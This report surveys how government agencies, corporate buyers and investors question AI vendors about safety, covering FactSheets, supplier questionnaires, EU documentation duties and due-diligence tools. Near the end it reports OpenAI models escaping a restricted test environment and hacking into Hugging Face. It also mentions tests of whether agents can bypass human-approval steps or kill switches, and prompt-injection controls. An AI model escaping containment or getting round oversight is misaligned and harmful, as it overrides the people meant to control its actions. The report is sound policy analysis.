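Most vendors also scored 1 on governance. When the Coalition asked vendors about their responsible AI strategy, many left the box blank, gave a broken link or said the work was still "in progress".

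### Why vendors held back

In interviews, vendors repeatedly brought up public-records laws, which let people request documents that government agencies hold. One vendor said that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act, and that its answers could reach a competitor. Small firms without much legal support were especially worried.

Vendors therefore tend to treat anything they write to an agency as public. Restricting access to a FactSheet in the Coalition's registry may not reassure them, since an agency with a copy might still have to release it. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, a local copy of the form, drops the Coalition's earlier warning about publication from its opening instructions, but this does not exempt the answers from a records request.

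Vendors were most protective of their methods, such as the instructions they give a model and the way they fine-tune it. "That's our edge," one told Kuehnert and colleagues. Protecting that edge is a good reason to keep methods secret but a weaker reason to withhold results, because a vendor could publish its error rate on a standard test without revealing how its product works. It might still worry that a rival would quote a poor result, but it would then be protecting its reputation rather than a trade secret.

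Many vendors also saw the FactSheet as advertising. The Coalition's registry works as a searchable marketplace, so the form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and another wrote in its FactSheet that its system could "revolutionize government operations". Some buyers encourage this approach. A finance specialist at a small city said they did not care about the programming and wanted to know how the product solved the problem.

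Many vendors do not know the answers because they build on another company's model. A firm that pays to use GPT-4 cannot see what data OpenAI trained it on or how it works internally. Some vendors suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form, because "everyone is using GPT".

On its form, the GovAI Coalition asks vendors for a "general description" and gives "large language model" as an example, so a vendor can answer without naming the model. If the Coalition asked for the model's name and version, agencies could look up the developer's own documentation.

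Vendors' dependence on other companies' models may explain many of their poor answers on training data. It does not explain why 21 vendors gave no performance results, because a vendor can test its own chatbot on questions from residents without knowing how GPT-4 was trained.

Some of those vendors may not have run a proper test. They would have little reason to admit this in an interview, and calling results confidential is easier than saying there are none. Kuehnert and colleagues deliberately avoid inferring companies' motives from their FactSheets, so their study cannot show how common this is.

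### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the FactSheet to start a conversation and not expect it to support a rigorous assessment. They argue that vendors will not reveal enough on a voluntary form that competitors can read, however well the Coalition words the questions. But vendors may say more once they know an agency and understand its needs.

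Vague answers can help an agency decide what to ask next. One vendor, asked when its system performs poorly, replied that this would "totally depend on the use case". An agency could describe its own use and ask for results from similar customers. Another vendor said it managed bias through mandatory human review. The agency could ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they check and how often they overrule the system.

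A privacy specialist at one agency said a vendor knew the agency was not trying to catch it out, so the vendor did its best, though its answer "wasn't perfect". In TechBetter's post, Dotan advises agencies not to expect everything at once and to judge a form by whether it contains enough for a useful discussion. She tells vendors not to treat the form as a product brochure.

The researchers do not think that conversation is enough by itself, and suggest combining it with independent audits, pilot projects and tests of the system. They also recommend that the Coalition not base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, because the certificate could make a well-written form look like evidence of a good product.

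This is sensible advice for an agency that already has a vague FactSheet. But the evidence that conversations produce better information is thin, consisting mainly of interviewees' opinions and recollections. The study does not compare what vendors wrote on the form with what they disclosed later.

*AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) looks at countries such as Canada and Brazil, which have built long technical checklists into government purchasing. It argues that completing these assessments takes AI experts, and that governments do not have enough of them. Talking to the vendor does not solve this shortage, because someone at the agency still has to notice that "human review" is an incomplete answer.

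### Buyers who want to compare products

Many agencies want a FactSheet to help them choose between products, and the GovAI Coalition has encouraged them to expect this. Its open letter said the form would help provide "evidence that the system fits our needs and is safe", and a guide to its templates compared the contents to "nutrition facts". FactSheets are harder to compare than nutrition labels, which give the same quantities in the same units, because vendors fill in the same headings using their own choice of measures and tests.

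Outside the Coalition, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues list comparability as one of four principles for AI documentation and recommend a well-defined format to achieve it. Vendors might also benefit. Most vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help them stand out from competitors.

Relying on conversations can make vendors harder to compare. If an agency asks one vendor about bias and another about data security, it learns different things about each. The vendor with the best salesperson may seem the most open. Unless somebody writes down the answers, the next city has to ask the questions again.

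Agencies sometimes also need written answers from vendors to complete their own public disclosures. Industry Insider's *DIR Chatbot Notice Offers Look at AI Disclosure Expectations* describes a public notice that the Texas Department of Information Resources issued about its website chatbot. Agencies may find such disclosures harder to complete if vendors cannot provide clear details.

The GovAI Coalition's design for the vendor registry included a section, visible only to agencies, where they could review AI products they had used. These reviews would depend less on vendors' claims, but an agency might not notice that a system was biased or might not want to admit that it had bought a bad one.

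The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has published a proposal for states to require AI fact sheets from vendors before awarding or renewing a contract. This would give agencies much more influence over vendors that refuse to answer. The answers themselves might not improve, because a vendor could still write "high accuracy". To get better answers, the state would also have to decide what counts as adequate and reject forms that fall short.

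New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, is more specific. It requires bias audits that use measures such as the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, the ratio is 0.6. A buyer can compare such figures more easily than paragraphs about fairness, although the figures also depend on who applied. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether requirements like these lead to better disclosure, but have not tested this.

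An agency could use the FactSheet to rule out unsuitable products, then give the remaining vendors the same 100 questions from its own residents. It could then compare the results without requiring vendors to reveal their methods. The agency would need staff to mark the answers, but for many services, knowledge of the service would matter more than knowledge of the technology.

A government buyer could also write the promised results into the contract. A Carnegie Endowment article (2024) calls both the FactSheet and the Coalition's standard contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI. One of its authors works for San José, so this is partly an insider's view.

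### How far the findings apply

The 39 FactSheets are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Kuehnert and colleagues report that hundreds of vendors have used the form. Those that submitted one to the Coalition chose to take part in a project about openness, and the researchers recruited interviewees partly through existing contacts. Vendors that did not take part may disclose even less, although some could be large companies that already publish extensive documentation.

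The interviews mainly reflect the views of small firms. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked for companies with 50 employees or fewer, and the ninth for one with at most 200. The study's explanations may therefore not apply to a company such as Microsoft, which has many lawyers and knows far more about the models it sells. The study does not give the sizes of the companies behind the FactSheets.

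The researchers were also volunteers in the Coalition and partnered with its leaders. This gave them access to vendors who might not have spoken to strangers, but it could have made them more sympathetic to keeping the form. They still published unflattering results about it.

Some of the scores depend on judgement. The CDT did not design its rubric for the FactSheet, and other researchers might have matched the rubric's topics to different questions or used a different threshold between a 1 and a 2. The finding that 21 vendors gave no performance results is more reliable, because checking for results mostly means looking for a number.

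All the evidence comes from US state and local government, where public-records laws may make vendors more cautious than elsewhere. Similar problems may exist in other parts of the US public sector. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025) reported that CDT researchers had found a lack of transparency about AI products for schools and confusion over what companies should disclose. At the federal level, Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticised a new purchasing memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

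The sample in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues included both public FactSheets and ones with restricted access, but neither the main text nor the appendices compare the two groups or give the number of forms in each. The study therefore doesn't show whether vendors disclose more when fewer people can read their answers. Even a difference in scores would have been hard to interpret, because vendors that ask for restricted access may have more to disclose. Asking the same vendors for a public version and a restricted one would be a better test.

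## How companies get safety answers from their AI suppliers

A private company can offer its AI suppliers more confidentiality than a city can, because public-records laws generally do not cover its files. Once the company signs a confidentiality agreement, a supplier has less reason to fear that a competitor will read its answers. But corporate buyers mostly ask how the supplier protects their own data, and the standard forms contain little about how a model could harm anyone else.

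### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant for its claims staff, and the vendor has built the product on a frontier developer's model. The purchase might go like this:

1. The insurer's security team sends the vendor a standard questionnaire.
2. The vendor sends back a link to its trust centre, a website where it keeps certificates, policies and prepared answers. Anyone can open some of the documents, but others need permission.
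3. The insurer signs a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor releases more documents, such as an auditor's full report.
4. The insurer asks about anything still unclear. The vendor answers some questions, refers others to the company that made the model, and declines the rest.

The prepared answers are usually short. SafeBase, which sells trust-centre software and names OpenAI as a customer, offers suppliers a list of the AI questions that buyers ask most often, compiled from the trust centres of more than 800 customers. In *Download the Top AI Security Questions Now*, SafeBase advises suppliers to write answers of two or three sentences where possible, upload them, let buyers find what they need and "close deals faster".

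This works well for a question such as whether the supplier trains its models on customers' data, because every buyer wants to know and the answer rarely depends on who is asking. It works badly for questions about how a system fails, because the supplier wrote its answer before it had heard of the insurer, and so the answer can't cover what happens when the assistant misreads a medical report attached to a claim.

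The main document that buyers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see is often a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Professional rules restrict who may read it, so some companies also publish a shorter version called SOC 3. OpenAI and Anthropic list their security certificates publicly in their trust centres and release full audit reports on request. Google has published some of its completed security questionnaires online.

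A SOC 2 report can show the insurer whether the supplier removes former employees' access to its systems, but it would not normally show whether the model can help someone write malware. Developers publish most of what they disclose about that in their system cards and safety frameworks, which the insurer could read without signing anything.

Companies also can't easily pass a supplier's restricted answers on to their own customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has completed HECVAT, a questionnaire that US universities use, but Fassinger, who designs systems for AWS's public-sector customers, warns that the answers are confidential and that AWS does not intend customers to use them to complete their own HECVAT. A small vendor whose product runs on AWS may therefore know the answer to a university's question and still have to send the university to AWS for it.

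Buyers and suppliers don't normally publish the follow-up questions asked in the fourth step, so outsiders can't tell how often suppliers refuse to answer or whether large customers get more information than small ones.

### The standard forms

Four widely available forms cover AI. One is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ, which the alliance updated in June 2026. It has 320 questions on 247 controls, which are specific safeguards that a company should have in place (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The alliance built it by extending its older questionnaire for cloud services, so many of the questions concern data centres, encryption keys, staff and backups. The controls are grouped into 18 domains, of which only model security is entirely new. Its 13 controls cover threats such as poisoned training data, theft of a model's weights and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides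 instructions in text that the model reads.

Each question comes with a control and a space for justification and evidence. In a completed cloud questionnaire from Google (2023), the first question is whether audit policies, procedures and standards are "established, documented, approved, communicated, applied, evaluated, and maintained". Google answered "Yes", marked the control as its own responsibility, and added that it carries out audits twice a year against several named standards. The form labels this explanation "Optional/Recommended", though it is more useful than the "Yes", which covers seven different things. Another column lets a supplier explain what the customer has to do, which matters when a vendor, a cloud company and a model developer share the work.

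The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) comes from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage risks from suppliers. According to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*, a corporate licence costs $7,000 a year, and AI is one of 21 domains, alongside topics such as physical security and human resources. Buyers can choose a short version with 128 questions, a standard one with 627 or a detailed one with 1,936. Mitratech's *SIG 2024* lists the AI domain as one of two additions that year. For the 2026 edition, Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) announced references to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, to help buyers judge suppliers' practices for "fairness, transparency, and accountability".

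Universities have used the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) since 2016. Version 4 has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI. *HECVAT 4* (2025), published by EDUCAUSE, the US association for technology in higher education, explains that suppliers first answer questions about their product, and their answers determine which other questions apply. Suppliers need to complete the form only once a year and can send the same copy to every university. Each university then decides which categories to score and can mark some items as "non-negotiable".

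That last feature lets a university treat an answer as a reason not to buy. The University of Massachusetts requires a HECVAT from every supplier of AI or machine learning products, so a supplier that refuses to fill in the form can lose the sale. Completing it takes several people, and EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* suggests passing it among those who know about security, infrastructure, privacy and accessibility. The list does not include the people who test models for dangerous behaviour.

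The Legal IT Innovators Group (Litig), a UK non-profit for technology staff in the legal sector, wrote the fourth form for law firms. Legal IT Insider's *Leading legal IT industry body launches due diligence questionnaire* lists six parts:

- technical and product details;
- security and compliance;
- integration and support;
- ethical and social impact;
- finances and contracts;
- risks under the EU's AI Act.

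Litig expects vendors with AI in their products to complete the form when they bid for work. Litig's chairman, Derek Southall, told Legal IT Insider that law firms need the answers partly because their own clients are asking and "it's their data".

None of the four publishers gives a breakdown of its questions into data security and dangerous capabilities, but their descriptions give a fair idea of the balance:

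| Form | Number of AI questions | Data security | Dangerous capabilities, misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | 320, many of them about general security | Probably at least 24 of the 247 controls, plus most of the 13 on model security | No domain of its own; the alliance is writing extra controls |
| SIG 2026 | No published figure; one domain of 21 | Several other domains, including privacy and access control | Not among the AI topics that Shared Assessments highlights |
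| HECVAT 4 | 32 of 321 | A main subject of the whole form | No published figure |
| Litig | No published figure | One of six parts covers security and compliance | Includes whether anyone could use the product for purposes that the EU prohibits |

The figure of 24 is an inference from Bregkou's reference to a data control numbered 24. It leaves out the many controls that protect data indirectly, such as those on encryption and staff access.

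Litig's question about prohibited purposes is the clearest example of a question about misuse, but the AI Act's list of prohibited practices covers things like social scoring and manipulating vulnerable people. A vendor could truthfully rule out everything on that list and still sell a model that helps criminals break into computers.

Buyers may also misread publishers' comparisons of their forms with laws. Bregkou reports that 85 of the alliance's 247 controls, or 34%, have no equivalent in the AI Act. These controls go beyond the Act mainly because it does not prescribe data-centre security. The figure does not show how much of the Act the list covers, and a vendor could implement all 247 controls and still have unmet legal duties.

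### Adding catastrophic risks to a buyer's form

The Cloud Security Alliance accepts in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) that its existing controls are not enough for the most serious risks. It argues that traditional risk frameworks do not account for systems that act autonomously and use tools at scale, and that many existing controls are too abstract to validate or too static to show how a system behaves while running. The annex would add controls for dangers such as loss of human oversight and set out what evidence a company must show for each.

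The proposed tests are more demanding than anything in an ordinary supplier questionnaire, and a company would be unlikely to pass them just by submitting a policy document. An assessor might check whether an AI agent can get around a step that needs human approval, or whether a kill switch still works under pressure.

But buyers will have to wait for registry entries, which the alliance planned to publish in the second half of 2027. It planned to write the controls by September 2026, make them testable by December and run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still listed developing the controls as the first phase when it presented the project to the press in August 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* now schedules the writing for "2026–2027" and keeps December 2027 as the completion date.

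The project's founding benefactor is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Philanthropic funding is what one would expect if buyers have little reason to pay for questions about harm to strangers. A philanthropist can pay for writing the questions, but corporate buyers will still have to decide whether to require answers. The insurer in the example might require them if its own insurers or regulators started asking for them.

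### What frontier developers have filed

The alliance publishes completed questionnaires in its STAR Registry, so a buyer can look up a supplier's answers before sending its own questions. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) says the registry holds more than 3,400 assessments and argues that it saves each buyer from questioning each vendor separately. But most of those assessments cover cloud services, because the alliance launched the AI part of the registry only in October 2025.

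OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appear in the registry, but none has an AI questionnaire under its own name. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* has one entry, a general cloud questionnaire covering the company's API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI last updated it in June 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu*, 2024), four months before the AI programme began.

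Security Boulevard reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and two software companies, Sierra and Zendesk, have submitted to the AI registry, and that Microsoft and Zendesk reached the second level within weeks. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has only a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a system for managing AI risks, but the entry has no answers to the alliance's questions about particular safeguards.

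Google has filed the most. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Google* has five entries, and the four for Google Cloud Platform, Workspace, Maps and the data analysis service Looker include the cloud questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Google Cloud Platform* (2017) shows that Google renewed that platform's questionnaire in June 2026. The entry also has two assessments by outside auditors.

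The registry also has an entry called "GCP", the usual abbreviation for Google Cloud Platform, with an AI questionnaire from August 2026, but it may not be Google's. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for GCP* (2026) does not name the company that filed it, and the entry is not among Google's own five. It may come from another company that runs its product on Google's cloud. A buyer should not treat the answers as Google's until the alliance or Google confirms who wrote them.

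A language model grades the answers that companies submit for the registry's Valid-AI-ted badge. The Cloud Security Alliance sends the score for each question privately to the company, which can then improve its answers and try again. Members of the alliance can resubmit as often as they like, and non-members up to ten times. The registry shows the badge but not the scores, so a company that passed at the first attempt looks the same as one that needed ten. Repeated attempts may well make the answers clearer, but they could also teach companies what kind of writing the grader scores highly.

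Universities used to have a similar resource, the Community Broker Index, which listed completed HECVATs. Its operators retired it in July 2025, according to *What Is the HECVAT?*, a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells risk-management software.

### What the EU makes model developers document

The forms so far depend on what a buyer thinks to ask. The EU instead tells developers of general-purpose AI models what to write down and who may see it. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form. Each item on the form has boxes for three possible readers:

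- the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- national authorities, which supervise AI systems in each member state;
- downstream developers.

Developers give downstream developers the items meant for them without a regulator having to intervene. The AI Office has to request its items, and national authorities request theirs through the AI Office. The table combines the form with the AI Act's extra duties for models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

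| Item | Downstream developers | National authorities | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy and intended uses | Yes | On request | On request | Not required |
| Type and sources of training data | Yes | On request | On request | A summary of the training content |
| How the developer obtained the data and looked for bias in it | No | On request | On request | Not required |
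| Computing power and energy used in training | No | On request | On request | Not required |
| Tests for systemic risks, including adversarial tests | No set item | On request | Yes, in a separate report | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Serious incidents | No set item | Where appropriate | Yes | Not required |

The fifth row matters most for safety. The AI Office receives a developer's account of whether its model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, but a vendor that builds on the model has no automatic right to that account. The vendor can request information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. Developers that signed the Code's transparency chapter promise to reply within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. But developers can protect trade secrets, and a vendor of claims software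 might struggle to explain why it needs the results of a weapons test.

The insurer is in an even weaker position. It uses the finished product rather than building on the model, so these items go to its vendor. If it built its own assistant through the developer's API, it would probably count as a downstream developer and could request these items itself.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Whether or not they sign, developers must comply with Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires them to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties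 unless they pose systemic risk.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a buyer with an unanswered SIG, a vendor that cannot get the required information can therefore complain to a regulator.

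### What US federal agencies must ask for

The US government has no equivalent form, but it is a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which issues purchasing rules to federal agencies, published memorandum M-26-04 to carry out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies must require vendors of large language models to follow the principles that a model should give truthful answers and be ideologically neutral.

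To check this, agencies have to obtain at least four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model card, system card or data card;
- guidance for the people who will use the product;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants to know more can ask how the developer trained the model and tested it for bias, what controls customers have, and what changes, if any, another company made to the model. The memo gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05*, issued in May 2026 for its contracting officers, links to the order and the memo.

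Under an older memo, M-25-22 of April 2025, agencies must include contract terms that stop vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. This is much the same protection that the insurer wants.

Requiring a model card could improve safety, because a vendor that has never published one must now produce one to make a sale. But the developer still decides most of what goes into the card, and the memo's purpose is to check for truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency could accept a card with detailed bias tests and nothing on cyberattacks. State and local agencies that use the GovAI FactSheet at least ask vendors their own questions. A federal buyer that wants to know about dangerous capabilities has to add that question to the contract documents.

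## What investors and other funders ask

A funder can write a question about dangerous capabilities into an investment agreement or a grant, just as a government buyer can write one into a contract. Whether the company agrees depends on how much it needs the funder's money. Many young companies need it badly, but the leading frontier developers can usually find another funder who asks for less.

### Who can insist on an answer

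A venture fund pools money from institutions such as pension funds and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. A start-up that is running out of cash will answer almost any question from such a fund and may agree to fix a problem before the deal closes, but a start-up with several offers can choose the fund that asks the fewest questions. After the deal closes, the fund's influence shrinks to the rights it has negotiated, such as a board seat or regular reports.

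Institutions question a fund's managers before committing money, and again when the managers raise their next fund. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), a newsletter from a network for responsible investing in venture capital, argues that institutions "have (more) power than they think", especially while funds are struggling to raise money. But an institution normally has no contract with the start-ups and learns about them through the fund.

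Shareholders in a listed company can question its managers, vote at its annual meeting or sell their shares. A small shareholder has little influence alone, so shareholders often act together. At Alphabet and Meta, however, the founders hold shares with extra votes, so even a large group of outside shareholders cannot outvote them.

Grantmakers have a lot of power over most of their applicants, who tend to be researchers and non-profits with few other sources of money. But they rarely get to question frontier developers, which no longer depend on grants. OpenAI did take a grant in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. A board seat is more useful to a funder than a completed application form because a board member can keep asking questions for years.

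### Why frontier developers can refuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised over $50 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025). Suppose one such developer is raising $10 billion, and a fund offers $50 million, or 0.5% of the total, on condition that the developer completes the fund's safety questionnaire. If other investors want more shares than are on sale, the developer can refuse and still raise the full amount.

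Answering would take staff time and could create a legal risk, because anti-fraud rules apply to private companies too. The fund has a strong reason to drop the condition, because if it lost the deal, it would have to tell its own investors that a questionnaire was the reason.

Very large investors, such as Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, could presumably demand detailed information. But they would ask their own questions and the answers would be confidential, so other investors would learn nothing. People who invest through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one investment, may have no contact with the developer.

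Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension fund trustee, argues in an opinion column for Institutional Investor (2026) that investors in private AI developers generally lack even the limited protections that public shareholders have. He also thinks investors have focused on the wrong risks. What they call "responsible AI" mostly concerns bias, privacy and explainability in systems already in use, whereas he defines AI safety as whether a system behaves as intended under stress and as it becomes more capable.

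Calvello's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says most investors had no due diligence question that would have revealed this risk. He suggests asking who outside a company can verify its controls, how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, and whether anyone has the authority to halt deployment and has ever used it. The last question is hard to answer with general policy language because it is about a specific event.

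Calvello addresses his list of questions to private equity firms, which often control the companies they own. A fund with a tiny stake in OpenAI could ask the same questions and get no answer. Calvello presents no data on how often funds ask such questions.

### Three tools for investors

In late 2025, Reframe Venture released its Responsible AI Due Diligence Tool with ImpactVC, a network of impact-focused venture funds, and Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns to give people more control over their data. The tool suggests questions based on a start-up's sector and stage. Reframe Venture stresses that the tool is "not a form to send directly to founders" and wants investors to choose the questions that matter for each deal.

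Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) lists blind spots and an unhealthy dependence on a supplier's model among the things the tool helps investors look for. This dependence can become expensive if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws the model. An investor who asks about it in conversation can press for details when the founder is vague. But two funds will rarely ask exactly the same questions, so they cannot easily compare the answers.

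The partners also published a primer on how AI works that promises "no superintelligence talk". Omitting that subject makes sense for a fund considering a scheduling app, but would be strange for one considering a frontier developer.

The investor version of the Responsible AI Question Bank uses 42 of the bank's 245 questions for detailed assessments of companies. Lee and colleagues developed it through a study of 28 companies that build or use AI, and chose five to ten questions to suit each company they interviewed. They wanted clear instructions for judging the replies so that the result would depend less on the assessor.

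The third tool, the AI Company Data Initiative, collects companies' answers centrally so that investors don't each have to ask for them. It is a free, voluntary survey that companies can complete without technical expertise (Thomson Reuters Foundation and the UN agency UNESCO, *Responsible AI in practice*, 2026). The foundation is the charitable arm of the news and information company Thomson Reuters. Fowler (2026), in *A new standard for AI adoption*, says it will share the data with its network of institutional, private equity and venture capital investors.

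| Tool | Example of a safety question or topic | Scored? | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Due Diligence Tool | Where "hidden technical, governance, or model-dependency debt may accumulate" | The fund forms its own judgement | The fund that asks |
| Investor version of the Responsible AI Question Bank | From the full bank: "Do you establish mechanisms that facilitate the system's auditability?" | An assessor judges the replies | The investor or assessor that asks |
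| AI Company Data Initiative | Whether the company has a policy to ensure that a human oversees its AI systems | Participants receive a scorecard comparing them with other companies | Investors in the foundation's network; the public sees overall results and some case studies |

All three examples would be reasonable questions for a bank or a hospital, but the answers would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company that keeps only basic logs could answer "yes" to the auditability question.

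Some funds have written their own lists of questions. Radical Ventures, which describes itself as the largest venture fund dedicated exclusively to AI, has published a framework based on its internal materials. Founders can read it before they meet the fund, which gives them time to fix problems or rehearse their answers.

### What venture investors believe and what they do

Reframe Venture and its partners surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026, and interviewed 30 venture investors and institutions. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents expect companies that handle data and AI more responsibly to do better financially. Among respondents with over five years' experience, 83% expect this.

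Venture capitalists' practice lags well behind their belief that responsible AI pays. The survey's research lead, Oliver Nixon, reports in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good". While 74% felt confident about ESG matters in general, 27% thought they had enough AI expertise in-house. The sample was 56, so about 41 people believed responsible AI pays, 15 thought they had the expertise and eight rated their firm's risk assessment as good.

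The sample probably exaggerates how widespread the belief is, because the partners distributed the survey within the Reframe Venture and ImpactVC communities, whose members are already interested in responsible investing. In December 2025 Reframe Venture had 50 responses and hoped to reach 100 within weeks, but only six more investors took part. If this group has trouble assessing AI risk, other venture investors are unlikely to do better.

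The practice figures are self-ratings, though, and investors who have thought hard about AI risk may rate themselves more harshly than those who have not. The published results also don't show how many investors question start-ups about safety or have turned down a deal because of the answers. The partners have some interest in finding a gap, since they offer investors tools and training to close it. Still, the survey was anonymous, so respondents had little reason to rate themselves too highly.

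Over 90% of respondents also saw a major opportunity in what Nixon calls the "responsibility stack", meaning products that help other companies use AI safely, such as monitoring and testing tools. This doesn't show that investors ask the rest of their portfolio about safety, because they can expect such products to sell well without asking.

### What institutions ask venture funds

About half of the respondents expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. Nixon writes that US institutions have started asking funds directly how they manage AI risk, partly because federal regulation is fragmented. Reframe Venture advises institutions to begin with a simple question, such as "how do you think about responsible AI". A fund manager can answer that with generalities, so the institution needs to know enough to ask a follow-up question.

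ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* describes an earlier study of 26 large institutions, three in four of which saw significant long-term investment risk in the harms of data and AI. Only 19%, or about five institutions, felt they had the expertise to develop an approach to responsible investing in this area, compared with 75% for ESG in general. The institutions tended to rely on the knowledge of fund managers, whom they admitted they could not evaluate properly. Since most venture investors in the later survey also said they lacked the expertise, each side may be counting on the other to understand the risk.

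Institutions have a standard questionnaire for venture funds, which covers responsible investment in general rather than AI specifically. Pandian and Dunbar wrote it for the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network, with a working group of 37 funds and institutions. They suspected that most ESG due diligence on venture funds remained "light touch" where it happened at all.

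PRI advises institutions to judge a fund's answers in light of its size, experience and influence over the companies it invests in, for instance through board seats. That is fair to a fund with three employees. But a fund with a small stake in a frontier developer could truthfully say it has no influence over it, and the institution would have nobody else to ask.

### What the AI Company Data Initiative found

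The initiative's first dataset covers 2,972 companies, but a company did not have to answer any questions to be in it. The foundation compiled the data as follows:

1. It collected each company's public documents, such as annual reports and privacy policies.
2. A language model filled in the survey where a document gave explicit evidence.
3. Staff spot-checked at least 10% of the sample.
4. The foundation invited companies to review the results and add to them.

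The headline figures combine answers from companies with what the language model found.

| What companies reported | Share of the 2,972 |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| Ability to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
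| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

Companies are much more likely to report a strategy than the controls that would put it into effect, which fits what Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO call a gap between strategy and practice. But the figures measure disclosure, and many companies may have controls they have not made public. The 87.6% without a reported policy on human oversight include both companies that said they had none and companies that gave no information.

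Company size probably also affects the results, because large companies publish more documents for a language model to read. About 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion reported an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Large companies may also be better organised, which could explain part of the gap.

The companies' own answers appear most clearly in eight case studies covering ten companies, including SAP, Vodafone, Telefónica and BASF. SAP said it reviews its AI governance framework twice a year and that a committee of technical experts and project leads meets every month. An investor could ask to see what that committee decided. But the foundation selected the case studies as examples of good practice, and they also draw on published documents, so they are a poor guide to how a typical company answers.

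Both the survey and the dataset mainly cover companies that use AI. The foundation chose large employers in 11 sectors, from utilities to real estate, and gave more weight to sectors where AI could affect workers most. Ten investors that together manage $1.2 trillion support the initiative, and each can nominate up to 100 companies from its portfolio. They can use the data to compare how two banks govern AI, but it would not help them much in assessing the developer that supplies both.

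### Shareholders who ask directly

Some shareholders question technology companies in person. The non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance convenes a coalition that had 64 investors by November 2025. Together they managed $11.3 trillion, a figure that covers all the assets they manage, not just their stakes in the companies they question. The investors ask each company to publish ethical principles for AI, show who oversees them, explain how it applies them to its products, and assess the effects of its AI on human rights.

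According to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 52 of the 76 companies the investors approached from 2022 responded in some way. Most semiconductor, telecoms and software companies were willing to talk. The largest US cloud companies, which also train or host many of the leading models, most obviously avoided dialogue. This is unsurprising, because they don't depend on any particular shareholder for money, which gives them bargaining power.

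Whether a company answers also seems to depend on who asks. Most companies in the core technology industries dealt with both the investors and the alliance's researchers, who compile a public benchmark, but some answered only the investors and others only the researchers.

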